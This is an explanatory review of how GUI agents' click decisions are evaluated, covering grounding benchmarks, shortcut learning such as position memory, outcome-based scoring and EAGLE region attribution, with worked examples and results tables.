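# Checking whether GUI agents click for the right reasons: evaluating the screen regions behind click decisions

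## What a click decision is, and what a right reason for it would be

A GUI agent is a multimodal model (one that takes in images as well as text) that operates a graphical user interface by reading screenshots and issuing actions such as clicks. At each step, the agent receives the current screen, the user's instruction and a record of earlier steps, then chooses an action. The resulting screen becomes the input to the next step. *Chart the Invisible* (2026) explains that if the target is in view, choosing a click means matching the instruction to an element by its meaning and then working out that element's coordinates. If the target is not in view, no click is right and the agent should scroll first.

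Evaluators usually check whether a click landed on the right element, but an agent can click the right element for a poor reason. For example, an agent that clicks a button only because such buttons are usually in that spot will miss it if a redesign moves it. To check for this, evaluators need to define what a good reason would be.

### From screenshot to coordinates

Most current models share one basic design, described in the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025). A vision encoder cuts the screenshot into a grid of square patches, typically 14, 16 or 32 pixels a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a visual token. A connector converts the visual tokens into the form a language model uses to represent words. The language model then takes the visual tokens and the instruction as one sequence and writes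 its answer in text tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The click is part of that text. Some models round each coordinate to one of a fixed set of bins, each with its own symbol, while others write it in ordinary digits. With digits, the "3" in a coordinate and the "3" in a sentence share one learned representation. The survey describes this as a possible source of ambiguity.

*Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows a typical record from its set of 936 single-step Android tasks. The user wants to search for a video site and bookmark a page. The answer starts with a thought about finding and tapping the browser icon on the home screen, and ends with a point, [591, 915]. The two numbers give the point's position in thousandths of the screen's width and height, measured from the top left corner.

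The agent in that study, AgentCPM-GUI, is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each token from the input and all the tokens before it. The thought can therefore influence the coordinates, and the first coordinate can influence the second. *Towards GUI Agents* (Kumbhar, Liao and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts a diffusion model, which starts with a fully masked answer and fills in the tokens over several rounds. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula for the whole process that reduces to (t, a) = VLM(I, O) for a single step with no history. The vision-language model takes the instruction I and the screenshot O, and outputs an optional thought t and an action a.

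Grounding is the step that finds the place on the screen an instruction refers to. Instructions can identify an element by position, appearance, function or a mixture of these. *GoClick* (2026) gives "the red close button in the settings menu" as an example of a mixture. To score the result, annotators draw a target box around the element the agent should click, recorded as (x1, y1, x2, y2) for the top left and bottom right corners.

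The click success rate is the share of test items on which the predicted point falls inside the target box. Some models predict a box instead of a point. Kumbhar and colleagues count a predicted box as correct when the action type is right and the box's centre lies inside the target box. Chen and colleagues report distance error alongside click success. This error is zero for a point inside the target box and otherwise the shortest straight-line distance from the point to the box's edge.

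### One screen, two agents

In an invented example, a screen 1,000 pixels wide and 2,000 pixels high shows a profile page, and the instruction is "Follow this account". The target is the Follow button, whose box is [700, 300, 900, 380]. A Like button of the same size is to its left, at [460, 300, 660, 380]. A click at (960, 460) would land 60 pixels to the right of the Follow button and 80 pixels below it, a distance error of 100 pixels.

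Two agents click the pixel (800, 340), the middle of the Follow button. Both write the point as [800, 170], in thousandths of the screen's width and height. Both clicks count as successes, with a distance error of zero. One agent found the button by reading the word "Follow" on it. The other relied on position memory. The Follow button was nearly always at the upper right of the profile pages in its training data, so the agent clicks that spot whether or not the button is there.

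Now the two buttons swap places. The label-reading agent clicks (560, 340) and follows the account. The position-memory agent still clicks (800, 340), which is now the middle of the Like button, and misses the target by 140 pixels.

A score based only on the click could not have told these agents apart on the original screen. Wang and colleagues criticise the standard benchmarks for this problem. The benchmarks show each screenshot once with one fixed instruction, so a model that has memorised where elements tend to appear looks the same as one that understands the layout.

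Ordinary training doesn't separate them either. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model example screens with target answers and adjusts its weights to make each token of the target answer more probable. In the data Chen and colleagues used, the target answer contains both the click and a thought distilled from a GPT model.

In reinforcement learning with a click reward, the model produces answers, a rule scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) notes that the rule is commonly the benchmark's own, so a point earns the reward if it falls inside the target box.

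While the buttons stay where they are, the label-reading agent and the position-memory agent produce the same coordinates and earn the same reward. An agent can only learn to read the label if the training screens vary, and poor data can teach it to rely on position instead. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026) describes agents that gathered practice clicks on simulated Android screens. The simulator tended to simplify pages and move their controls towards the middle. On a real stopwatch screen, the Lap button sits at the left edge, at x = 149. The simulated version dropped that button and centred the rest, and the agent clicked at about x = 499. On an account page, the real toggle was at x = 919, but the agent clicked at x = 501. The collected clicks leaned towards the centre, and fine-tuning on them lowered click accuracy. These two examples were hand-picked, so they show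 how a position habit can get into the data but not how often it does.

### What "the reason for a click" can mean

The phrase has at least three senses, and much of the disagreement about GUI agents comes from sliding between them.

In the causal sense, the reason for a click is whichever features of the screen or the instruction would have led to a different click if they had been different. The label-reading agent's click depends on where the word "Follow" is, while the position-memory agent would click the same spot even if the button disappeared. *Agent-ScanKit* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that several real agents kept clicking near the same spot after the target was gone from the screenshot.

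In a second sense, the reason for a click is whatever an attribution method highlights. Region attribution ranks parts of the screenshot by how much they support the model's output, and usually shows the ranking as a heat map. The ranking is a measurement that depends on the method and on which part of the output is examined. Chen and colleagues, who build a training method on such rankings, warn that overlap between the highlighted region and the target does not prove that the click causally depended on the target.

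What an agent writes before a click may not reflect how it chose where to click. The position-memory agent may well write "Tap the Follow button", since the instruction already contains the word "Follow". Wang and colleagues describe a failure called location hallucination, in which a model names the correct element in its reasoning and then gives made-up coordinates.

All three can disagree about one click. Suppose an agent reads the label when it writes its thought but chooses its coordinates out of habit. The thought would name the Follow button, and a heat map for the whole answer might well highlight that button, but the click would stay in the same place when the buttons were swapped.

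An off-target cue is anything that drives the click other than the intended element and the context the task needs. For example, an agent told to click the button above "Email" has to find the word "Email" even though it must not click it, so the word is part of that context.

In the example above, the cue is usual position. Cheng and colleagues suspected this cue from the start, and gave the example of confirm buttons, which tend to appear at the bottom right.

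Models can also confuse the target with a prominent element nearby. Wang and colleagues found models that mistook a light-coloured button for a search box, and a spreadsheet's formula bar for the browser's search bar, because both are white rectangles near the top of the screen. Chen and colleagues report a real failure that resembles the Follow and Like screen. The target was a follow button, but the attribution for their ordinary fine-tuned agent centred on the like button. The agent returned a status message and never clicked, so the case shows a misplaced highlight, not a click that the like button caused.

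A model can also click the wrong element because its text matches the instruction. Wang and colleagues describe one failure in which a model clicks the label "First Name" when the instruction calls for the input field below it. On the invented profile page, a line reading "Follow us on other platforms" could cause the same mistake.

Finally, an agent may choose its action mostly from the wording of the instruction, with little use of the screen. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit cite research that traces invented content in vision-language models to heavy reliance on the language prior, the model's predictions about which words follow which. The research also finds that the image has less influence as the answer grows longer. Cheng and colleagues tested for reliance on wording by giving agents only the step instruction. On their scale, where higher values mean stronger reliance, AgentCPM-GUI scored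 99.3 for waiting and 95.2 for pressing the back or home key. Neither action needs a location, so the scores do not apply directly to clicks.

Crossing the outcome of a click with its evidence gives four cases, shown here on the invented screen.

| | On-target evidence | Off-target evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Click inside the target box** | The agent reads "Follow" and clicks the button | Position memory leads to the Follow button in its usual place |
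| **Click outside the target box** | The agent picks out the Follow button but writes coordinates just below it | The buttons have swapped, and position memory leads to Like |

A success rate doesn't distinguish between the two upper cases or between the two lower ones. There are published examples of the less obvious combinations, though they rely on different senses of "reason". For a right click with doubtful evidence, Chen and colleagues show two versions of one agent that both correctly click a checkmark, while their heat maps highlight different parts of the screen. Here, "evidence" is meant only in the attribution sense.

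*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) uses the category "grounding error" for wrong clicks with good evidence. It applies only when the agent's written reasoning identifies the correct visible target but the action misses it or fails to activate it. Because this test relies on the stated reasoning, it doesn't show whether the misplaced coordinates depended on the target at all. The remedy depends on whether they did, because an agent that sees the button but aims badly needs better precision, while one that only repeats the instruction needs to learn to look at the screen.

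### Where the concern comes from

The worry is older than GUI agents. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) separated two properties of a classifier. It is accurate if most of its predictions are correct, but it is right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem.

One of their tests used images of handwritten digits with a small grey square added in a random corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in the test, compared with 98% and 96% without the squares. To address this, they marked the pixels that should not matter and added a term to the training loss that penalises the model's sensitivity to them.

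Another of their experiments is closer to the case of the two agents. Either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row, would classify every image correctly, so the labels alone didn't determine which rule the network would learn. It learned the corner rule each time they restarted training. When they penalised sensitivity to the corners, it learned the top-row rule.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the term "shortcut" for many such cases, meaning a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. For example, a network may recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on. In a toy example much like the Follow button case, they trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other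 two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when location no longer predicted the shape. They also warned against assuming that a machine with human-like results must be using a human-like strategy.

A rule for choosing clicks can meet one of the two conditions in the 2017 definition without meeting the other. Changing the screen tests whether the rule generalises. Checking whether it agrees with expert knowledge requires someone to say beforehand which parts of the screen should count, and for GUI agents that has mostly meant the target box.

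Researchers judge clicks in four ways:

- A correct click is enough, since the user wants the right button pressed and has no stake in how the agent found it.
- The evidence for a click has a location on the screen, so an evaluator should use region attribution to check that it falls on the intended element.
- Only changing the screenshot or the instruction, and watching whether the action changes with it, shows what a click depends on.
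- The agent's stated reasoning is a claim about the screen and about its own next action, and an evaluator should check it against both.

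## The view that a correct click is enough

Supporters of judging clicks by result alone can point out that a habit such as position memory does the user no harm unless it causes wrong clicks, which would show up in a large enough test. On this view, the success rate already reflects everything about the agent's reasons that matters to users.

Judging clicks by their result also takes little work. An annotator draws each target box once, and a short script can then score any number of models against the boxes. The script needs only the point a model returns, so it works on commercial models with private weights.

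Other people can also check the scores. *Seg2Click* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that its 9-billion-parameter model scores 92.06% on ScreenSpot, 94.10% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 55.22% on ScreenSpot-Pro, three standard sets of grounding tests. Tian, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran the same model in *PixelOne* and got 92.14%, 94.42% and 55.34%. The results differ by one, four and two test items.

Evaluators judge whole tasks in much the same way. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Epoch AI reports the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, regardless of the steps it took.

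### How the benchmarks score a point

ScreenSpot and ScreenSpot-v2 each have 1,272 items from mobile, desktop and web interfaces. ScreenSpot-v2 corrected wrong boxes and ambiguous instructions in 11.3% of the items. ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 items from high-resolution professional software, where the targets are often tiny. Each item has one target box, and a click counts as correct if it lands inside that box.

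Evaluators differ on whether to accept points exactly on the box's edge. Wang and Huang accept them, while the script used in *Bel* (2026) requires the point to be strictly inside. That script reads only the point, not the action name. One small model often copied part of the prompt in place of the action name, and those answers still counted as clicks.

The *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* averages over all items and uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. A score of 55.22% therefore means 873 correct clicks out of 1,581.

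The table below gives scores from late 2026, in per cent. The first row comes from Wang and Huang, and the next three come from tests that Tian and colleagues ran. *ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the fifth, for a model that looks again at enlarged parts of the screenshot before it answers. The last two come from the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026).

| Model | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
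|---|---|---|---|
| Seg2Click-9B | 92.06 | 94.10 | 55.22 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 91.67 | 94.03 | 69.64 |
| PixelOne-Pro-35B-A3B | 91.67 | 94.50 | 72.04 |
| UI-Venus-2-9B | 93.32 | 96.23 | 72.04 |
| ConClick-8B with ReClick | – | – | 72.36 |
| UI-Venus-2-27B | – | – | 74.1 |
| Qwen-UI-Agent-27B | – | – | 76.6 |

*Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) reports 75.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro with another method that focuses on selected parts of the screenshot. Progress on this benchmark has been fast. SeeClick, a grounding model from 2024, scores 1.1% in Wang and Huang's comparison.

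Models have much less room to improve on ScreenSpot-v2. Those in the table with a score on it miss between 48 and 76 of the 1,272 items, few enough that it matters whether the misses are really errors.

### When a click outside the box is right

Suppose the invented profile page also had a plus icon next to the account's name that followed the account when clicked. An agent that clicked the icon would do what the user wanted, but the benchmark would mark the click wrong because the target box covers only the Follow button.

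*Right Click, Wrong Box* proposes a definition of success that fixes this. Let s be the current state of the interface, p a point on the screen, and o(s, p) the outcome of clicking p in that state. The target outcome is the most common outcome among points inside the target box, excluding points where a click does nothing. A click is outcome-correct if o(s, p) equals the target outcome, even if p is outside the box. A click inside the box can also be incorrect, since part of the box may not respond to clicks.

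To apply the definition, the researchers built a probe for live web pages. The probe hovers over a point, records the page, clicks, waits for the page to settle and records it again. It classifies the outcome as navigation to another page, a new window, a request to change data on the server, a dialog, a visible change on the page, or no effect. It blocks navigation and changes to the server so that every click starts from the same state.

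They ran the probe on two websites they hosted themselves: Gitea, which stores code, and Oscar, an online shop. As a check, they clicked the centre of every target box, which should always give the target outcome. It did for 98.1% of items on Gitea and 98.7% on Oscar, so differences between runs of the website explain at most a small part of the results.

The probe can still treat clicks as equivalent when a user would want to distinguish their outcomes. On one Gitea page, the Delete links for three different labels all opened the same confirmation dialog, and the probe counted clicks on them as equivalent. This was one of two false positives among 30 cases the researchers checked by hand.

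The box didn't match the area where a click gave the target outcome for 17.7% of working targets on Gitea and 31.2% on Oscar. Most mismatches came from duplicates, such as a product's picture and title, which usually open the same page.

The researchers then executed the clicks of three grounding models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 17.6% to 20.5% of the clicks that landed outside the box were outcome-correct on Gitea, and 29.7% to 38.1% were on Oscar. Counting these clicks as successes raised each model's success rate by about two points.

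The results on Gitea suggest that the outcome rule, though more generous than the box rule, does not simply let bad clicks through. For 193 items, several elements matched the instruction and all did the same thing. The models scored 28.5% to 35.2% on these items under the box rule and 90.7% to 100% under the outcome rule. For another 301 items, the matching elements did different things, and the models got about a third right under either rule.

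The instructions in this test quoted the target's text, which makes it easy to pick a duplicate with the same text. When a language model rewrote them as tasks a user might give, 14.3% of the rejected clicks on Gitea and 34.8% on Oscar had the correct outcome. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the original wording, although about one in ten of the rewrites was unusable.

Nobody can execute a click on a saved screenshot, so for ScreenSpot-v2 the researchers judged the clicks by eye. They took predictions from 11 models and sampled 360 places where clicks had missed the box, without seeing which model had made which click. They judged that 22 of these clicks would have had the same effect as clicking the target and 321 would not, and they could not decide on 17. Of the decided cases, 6.4% were outcome-correct. Two independent reviewers judged 60 of the clicks and agreed with the original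 labels on at least 95% of them.

The share was 14.4% on web screenshots but about 1% on mobile and desktop ones. Web pages often have several places to click for the same action, while a control in a mobile or desktop app usually responds in only one area. The box rule is therefore close to correct for apps but noticeably too strict for websites.

It is also stricter on good models than on weak ones. Of the rejected clicks made by one of the three strongest models, 20.6% were outcome-correct, compared with 2.9% of those made only by the smaller models. The 20.6% figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.7% to 31.6%.

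Correcting for these clicks adds between 0.2 and 1.8 points to a model's score on ScreenSpot-v2. That is enough to affect close comparisons, since the median gap in recent papers between a new model and the strongest earlier one of its size is 1.15 points. The correction shrinks UI-Venus-1.5-8B's lead over GTA1-7B from 2.9 points to 1.7. Changing only the random seed used in training also moved the score by up to 2.6 points, and none of the 29 papers the researchers examined had measured this variation. Using outcomes instead of boxes as the training reward brought no stable gain.

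### What wrong clicks reveal

A success rate counts all misses the same, but they can have very different consequences. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent told to review an invoice. A click on the empty background may do nothing, while a click on "Pay now" could start a payment.

They collected 161,640 predictions from 10 models on five datasets and sorted the wrong clicks in two ways. First, they used a program that detects elements in screenshots to determine whether each click landed on another interface element or on the background. Second, they checked whether the click fell near the target, inside a rectangle three times the target's width and height, or farther away.

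Across the five datasets, between 74% and 88% of wrong clicks hit another element. Clicks spread evenly over the screen would have done so much less often, with medians between 22.7% and 39.3%. Two annotators reviewed 100 clicks that the program had classed as hitting a non-target element and confirmed 92 of them. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed 500 such errors and judged that in 94% of them only the annotated target fitted the instruction. Most of these clicks therefore seem to be real mistakes rather than clicks on duplicates of the target.

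Different models also tend to make the same mistake. On 55% to 79% of the items that at least two models got wrong, two or more models chose the same wrong element.

A higher success rate doesn't guarantee fewer clicks on wrong elements. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-Libra-8B scored 54.84% and UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 49.65%. But GUI-Libra-8B clicked a wrong element in 38.20% of all its predictions, compared with 33.02% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which clicked the background more often. A user who fears accidental payments might prefer the model with the lower score. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting error types alongside accuracy, and someone who judges agents only by results could readily agree.

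It is harder to tell from the type of error why an agent went wrong. After the Follow and Like buttons swap places, the position-memory agent clicks Like, which counts as a wrong element near the target. An agent that mistook the Like icon for a follow icon would be classified the same way.

Beating random clicks doesn't show that an agent used the screen. An agent that ignores the screen and clicks where buttons usually are will still hit buttons far more often than chance. Shared mistakes are also inconclusive. Models could make the same wrong choice because two labels look alike or because they learned the same habits from similar training data.

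Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, tried to get closer to the cause. They placed icons at random on a desktop wallpaper, so that they knew the position of every icon, and asked a model to find one of them. They then sorted each answer with a fixed series of checks:

1. If the point is inside the target box, the response is correct.
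2. If it is outside but within a set distance of the target box, it is a biased hallucination.
3. If it is within that distance of some other icon, it is a misleading hallucination.
4. Otherwise, it is a confusion hallucination.

Tao and colleagues take a biased hallucination to mean that the model recognised the right icon but aimed slightly off. This reading is unreliable on a crowded screen because the check for distance from the right icon comes before the check for whether the click landed on another one. After the swap on the profile page, the position-memory agent clicks the middle of the Like button, 140 pixels from the Follow button. With a distance limit of 150 pixels, the click would count as a near miss on Follow, but with a limit of 100 it would count as misled by Like.

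Tao and colleagues also looked at how certain the models were. Before writing a token, a model gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit. For a coordinate such as 0.71, the digit 7 largely determines the position. They expected a model that had found its target to give one digit the highest score and neighboring digits fairly high scores, since 6 and 8 would put the click nearby. They proposed the Peak Sharpness Score (PSS) to measure this pattern.

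Let v0 to v9 be the scores of the ten digits and m the highest of them. If the highest-scoring digit is between 1 and 8, the PSS combines the average slope from digit 0 up to the peak with the average slope from the peak down to digit 9, weighted by the length of each side. It then multiplies the result by m and by a constant, 4.5. In an average slope, all the steps between the two ends cancel out, so the formula reduces to:

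PSS = m × (m − (v0 + v9) / 2)

The PSS therefore depends only on the peak and the scores of 0 and 9. If the digit 7 scores 0.8 and both 0 and 9 score zero, the PSS is 0.64 whether the remaining 0.2 goes to 6, right beside the peak, or to 2, on the other side of the screen. The PSS measures how far the top digit stands out, but it can't detect the smooth slope around the peak that it was meant to capture.

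On ScreenSpot, the average PSS did differ between types of response:

| Model | Correct | Biased | Other wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| ShowUI-2B | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| UGround-V1-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

Tao and colleagues found no significant difference in PSS between correct and biased responses, while other wrong responses scored significantly lower than both. This fits their idea that a near miss is a problem of aim. However, scores vary widely within each group, with standard deviations between 0.24 and 0.33, so the PSS of a single click is weak evidence of its type. The models tested are also small by the standards of late 2026. Finally, computing the PSS requires the model's logits, while judging by result requires only the click, which is one of its main advantages.

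### What the result leaves open

Even a better definition of success can't distinguish the label-reading agent from the position-memory agent while the buttons stay in their usual places. The outcome o(s, p) depends only on the interface state s and the clicked point p, so two agents that click the same point in the same state get the same grade.

We also can't tell from an agent's certainty whether it clicked for the right reason. An agent that has seen the Follow button in the same place thousands of times may give those coordinates very high probability without relying on the current screen.

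A larger test will expose position memory only if it includes screens where clicking the remembered position is wrong. Screens with no target are useful because clicking the usual spot on them shows that the agent is relying on memory. OSWorld-G, another grounding benchmark, has 54 of these among its 564 items. But click success rate can't score these items because they have no target box, and both *GroundCascade* (2026) and Zhang and colleagues left them out.

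To learn what a click depended on, an evaluator has to compare the agent's clicks on two versions of the same screen. Scoring clicks on more varied screens, as a supporter of judging by result might suggest, does not make this comparison, because each click is scored separately. *GlassGround* (2026) notes that some newer benchmarks, including GUI-Perturbed, control features such as layout and the position of the target. Each click on these benchmarks is still scored as a hit or a miss.

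## The view that the evidence can be located on the screen

Region attribution can examine a click using only the screenshot on which the agent clicked. In the most direct methods, a program makes copies of that screenshot with parts hidden and records how probable the agent's original answer remains for each copy.

Supporters hope to detect the position-memory agent while its clicks are still correct. A heat map of a correct click on the original page could show that the Follow button contributed little to the agent's decision.

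Heat maps can also help a developer decide what to repair after a wrong click. If the agent should have clicked Follow but the heat map is strongest on the Like button, the agent may have confused the two. If the map is strongest on Follow and the click landed just below it, the agent more likely failed to turn the region into accurate coordinates. *One Forward Beats Two* (2026) describes this second failure, in which a model's intermediate layers hold strong evidence about the target region, but the evidence fades as the model writes the coordinates, and the click narrowly misses.

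The earliest heat maps gave each pixel or region an importance score. A map could look plausible without reflecting how the model worked, so researchers began to show or hide the highlighted regions and check whether the output changed. According to *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026), some later methods search directly for the regions that score best on this kind of test.

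### How EAGLE ranks the regions

EAGLE is one of these search methods. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) designed it for multimodal models that write text and tested it on image captions and questions about images. Their paper, *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. Chen, Sun and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, used EAGLE on the Android tasks described earlier.

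EAGLE first divides the image into N regions using SLICO, an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into superpixels. The main experiments on photographs used 64 regions, and the Android study used 50. On the invented profile page, 50 regions would cover 40,000 pixels each on average, while the Follow button covers only 16,000. A solid-colour button may get its own region, but that region could also include some of the background.

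The evaluator then picks which output tokens to explain, which can be the coordinates, one word of the thought or the whole answer. Chen, Sun and colleagues explained the thought and the click together.

Next, EAGLE scores sets of regions. For a set S and chosen tokens t1 to tn, the score has two parts:

insight(S) = Σ p(ti | only S visible)

necessity(S) = Σ [1 − p(ti | S hidden)]

F(S) = insight(S) + necessity(S)

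Both sums run over the n chosen tokens. Each p is the probability the model assigns to a token given the altered image, the prompt and all the earlier tokens of its original answer. Using the original tokens this way, called teacher forcing, keeps the model from producing a different answer when part of the screen is missing. Each token has equal weight, so a long thought can outweigh the few tokens that give the coordinates.

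The insight score is high if S is enough to produce the answer, and the necessity score is high if the answer becomes unlikely without S. The two scores can differ. If a page had two identical Follow buttons, either might be enough to make an agent write "Follow" in its thought, but hiding one would change little because the other would still be visible.

EAGLE then ranks the regions by greedy search. It scores each region alone and keeps the best one. It then tries adding each remaining region, keeps the best pair, and continues until it has ranked them all. For N regions, this takes N + (N − 1) + ... + 1 = N(N + 1)/2 evaluations, which is 1,275 for 50 regions and 2,080 for 64. Each evaluation uses two altered images, one with only the chosen regions visible and one with them hidden. Checking every possible subset of 50 regions would take more than a quadrillion evaluations.

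An evaluator who needs only the highest-ranked regions can stop the search early. During training, Chen, Sun and colleagues searched for at most two regions per screenshot, which takes no more than 99 evaluations.

Greedy search can miss good combinations of regions. An agent told to click the button above "Email" needs to see both the word and the button, but neither may score well alone. Greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score for a set of a given size if the score is submodular, meaning that each region adds less the later it joins the set. EAGLE's score is only approximately submodular, so Chen, Guo and colleagues guarantee a smaller fraction of the best score, 1 − e^(−γ), where γ is at most 1 and measures how close the score is to being submodular. At γ = 0.5, the guarantee drops to 39%.

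### The two agents compared

Suppose the program cuts the invented profile page into four regions: the Follow button, the Like button, the account's name and picture, and the rest of the layout. Suppose also that the click is a single token, which keeps the arithmetic short, and that both agents give it a probability of 0.90 on the full screen. The table shows invented probabilities for each region.

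| Region | Label-reading agent: alone / hidden | Score | Position-memory agent: alone / hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow button | 0.60 / 0.35 | 1.25 | 0.15 / 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Rest of the layout | 0.20 / 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.55 / 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Name and picture | 0.15 / 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.10 / 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Like button | 0.10 / 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.20 / 0.75 | 0.45 |

When the label-reading agent sees only the Follow button, the probability of the click is 0.60. When the button is hidden, the probability is 0.35. The button's score is therefore 0.60 + (1 − 0.35) = 1.25, the highest of the four. For the position-memory agent, the rest of the layout scores highest, at 0.55 + (1 − 0.25) = 1.30, because that agent infers where the button should be from the page around it.

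The pointing game scores such a ranking as pass or fail. An attribution passes if its strongest point or region falls on the target. Both agents click the Follow button, but only the attribution for the agent that reads the label passes.

To rank the remaining regions for the label-reading agent, EAGLE adds each one separately to the Follow button. Suppose adding the layout brings the score to 1.55, the name and picture to 1.45, and the Like button to 1.35. The layout takes second place because it gives the highest score. If adding the name and picture next raises the score to 1.75, and then adding the Like button raises it to 1.85, the gains after the first region are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

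EAGLE uses these gains to colour the heat map. The first region gets a value of 0, and each later region gets the previous region's value minus the size of its gain. The four values here are 0, −0.30, −0.50 and −0.60. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they become 1, 0.50, 0.17 and 0.

The order is easier to interpret than the colours. Suppose instead that the name and picture together added 0.05, and the Like button added another 0.05. A layout that added 0.30 would get a value of 0.25, while one that added 0.05 would get 0.67. The layout that contributed less would look more important, because the more a region adds, the further the formula drops its value from that of the region above.

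### Testing a ranking

Researchers usually judge a ranking of regions by two tests that became standard with a 2018 method called RISE. The insertion test starts from a blank image and adds regions from the top of the ranking down. If the ranking is good, the model's original answer becomes probable early. The deletion test starts from the full image and removes regions in the same order, so the probability should fall quickly. Each test's score is the area under the probability curve, so a good ranking scores high on insertion and low on deletion.

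For the label-reading agent, the insertion curve would run 0.60, 0.75, 0.85, 0.90, averaging about 0.78. If the ranking were reversed, the curve could run 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.90, averaging about 0.39. Both curves end at 0.90 because the whole screen is visible by then.

Chen, Guo and colleagues compared EAGLE with two gradient-based methods, LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++. The table shows the results for captions written by Qwen2.5-VL 7B, an open model.

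| Method | Insertion | Deletion | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.5605 | 0.5464 | 47.17 GB |
| IGOS++ | 0.5603 | 0.5072 | 96.90 GB |
| EAGLE | 0.7006 | 0.4597 | 17.68 GB |

EAGLE had the best result in every column, though Chen, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that its step-by-step search scales less well than lighter visualisation methods. EAGLE uses less memory than gradient methods because it only runs the model forwards, while they also run it backwards and have to store intermediate results.

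Other researchers have made greedy search faster. *PhaseWin* (2026) describes a phased method that discards unpromising regions and closely compares only the best candidates. On object-level tasks, *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025) reports keeping over 95% of greedy search's faithfulness with about 20% of the computation. The same reduction would cut EAGLE's 1,275 evaluations for 50 regions to about 255, though the result on objects may not hold for long text answers.

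EAGLE's lead was smaller when the model answered questions about images. Its insertion score was 0.7824, compared with 0.7505 for LLaVA-CAM and 0.7394 for IGOS++. Chen, Guo and colleagues explain that much of such an answer comes from reasoning and language priors, so the choice of regions makes little difference. They also tried scoring only "sensitive" tokens, whose score changed by more than 0.2 when the whole image was masked. For captions, this widened EAGLE's lead, with a score of 0.6337 against 0.4467 for LLaVA-CAM and 0.4400 for IGOS++. The same restriction would make sense for clicks, since an agent can predict the brackets and field names in its answer without seeing the screen.

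These two tests favour EAGLE because its search maximises almost exactly what they measure. Removing either half of the search objective made the result on one of the tests worse. Deletion worsened from 0.4597 to 0.5253 with only the insight score, and insertion fell from 0.7006 to 0.6176 with only the necessity score. The results show that EAGLE finds regions that matter under masking, but a method with a different aim could score worse on these tests without being wrong about the model.

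The pointing game is a more independent test, since EAGLE doesn't use the annotated boxes. Chen, Guo and colleagues checked whether the strongest point for a caption word naming an object fell inside that object's box. With Qwen2.5-VL 7B, it did 77.9% of the time for EAGLE, 67.3% for IGOS++, 53.7% for TAM (described below) and 21.8% for LLaVA-CAM. EAGLE's point fell within the object's exact outline 73.8% of the time.

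A pointing game can fail because the method missed what the model relied on, or because the model relied on something other than the object. Using the game to compare methods therefore assumes that the model relied on the object it named, while using it to judge an agent assumes that the method works. Chen, Sun and colleagues used it to judge agents, with the target box as the standard, and their ordinary fine-tuned agent passed on 81.5% of items.

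The number of regions had little effect on the insertion score for captions, which was 0.6869 with 36 regions, 0.6901 with 50 and 0.7006 with 64. The number may matter more on screenshots, because buttons are often much smaller than the objects people mention in captions.

### Tracing an error to a region

EAGLE's experiments on hallucinated objects come closest to debugging. Chen, Guo and colleagues asked a model questions such as whether a photograph contains a bicycle, and kept the ones it answered wrongly. If the model had wrongly answered "Yes", they measured how each region of the photograph affected the correct token, "No", rather than "Yes". They then hid the regions responsible for the error, a few at a time, and asked the question again.

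With Qwen2.5-VL 7B, hiding at most 10% of the regions corrected 73.9% of the errors. The other three methods corrected between 22.5% and 35.4% under the same limit, so hiding part of the picture does not by itself explain the improvement. In one case, the model had mistaken a reflective surface for a phone screen. In another, a circular pattern in the background had led it to report a bicycle.

A developer could do the same with a wrong click by explaining the coordinates of the correct button. If hiding the Like button made those coordinates much more probable, a good first hypothesis would be that the agent confused the two buttons. The developer must already know the correct answer, so the procedure is limited to analysing past errors.

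### Separating the screen from the language prior

Some region always ranks first, even if the screen barely influenced the answer. Chen, Guo and colleagues therefore added an influence score, which estimates how much each token depends on the image rather than the language prior.

The simplest check would be to compare the token's probability with and without the image. That can mislead, because the probability may rise as the first regions appear and fall again as others join them. The two ends could be equal even though the image mattered in between. The influence score uses the whole insertion curve instead. Let p(r) be the token's probability when the top r regions are visible and p_min the lowest value on the curve. Then:

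I = Σ [p(r) − p_min]

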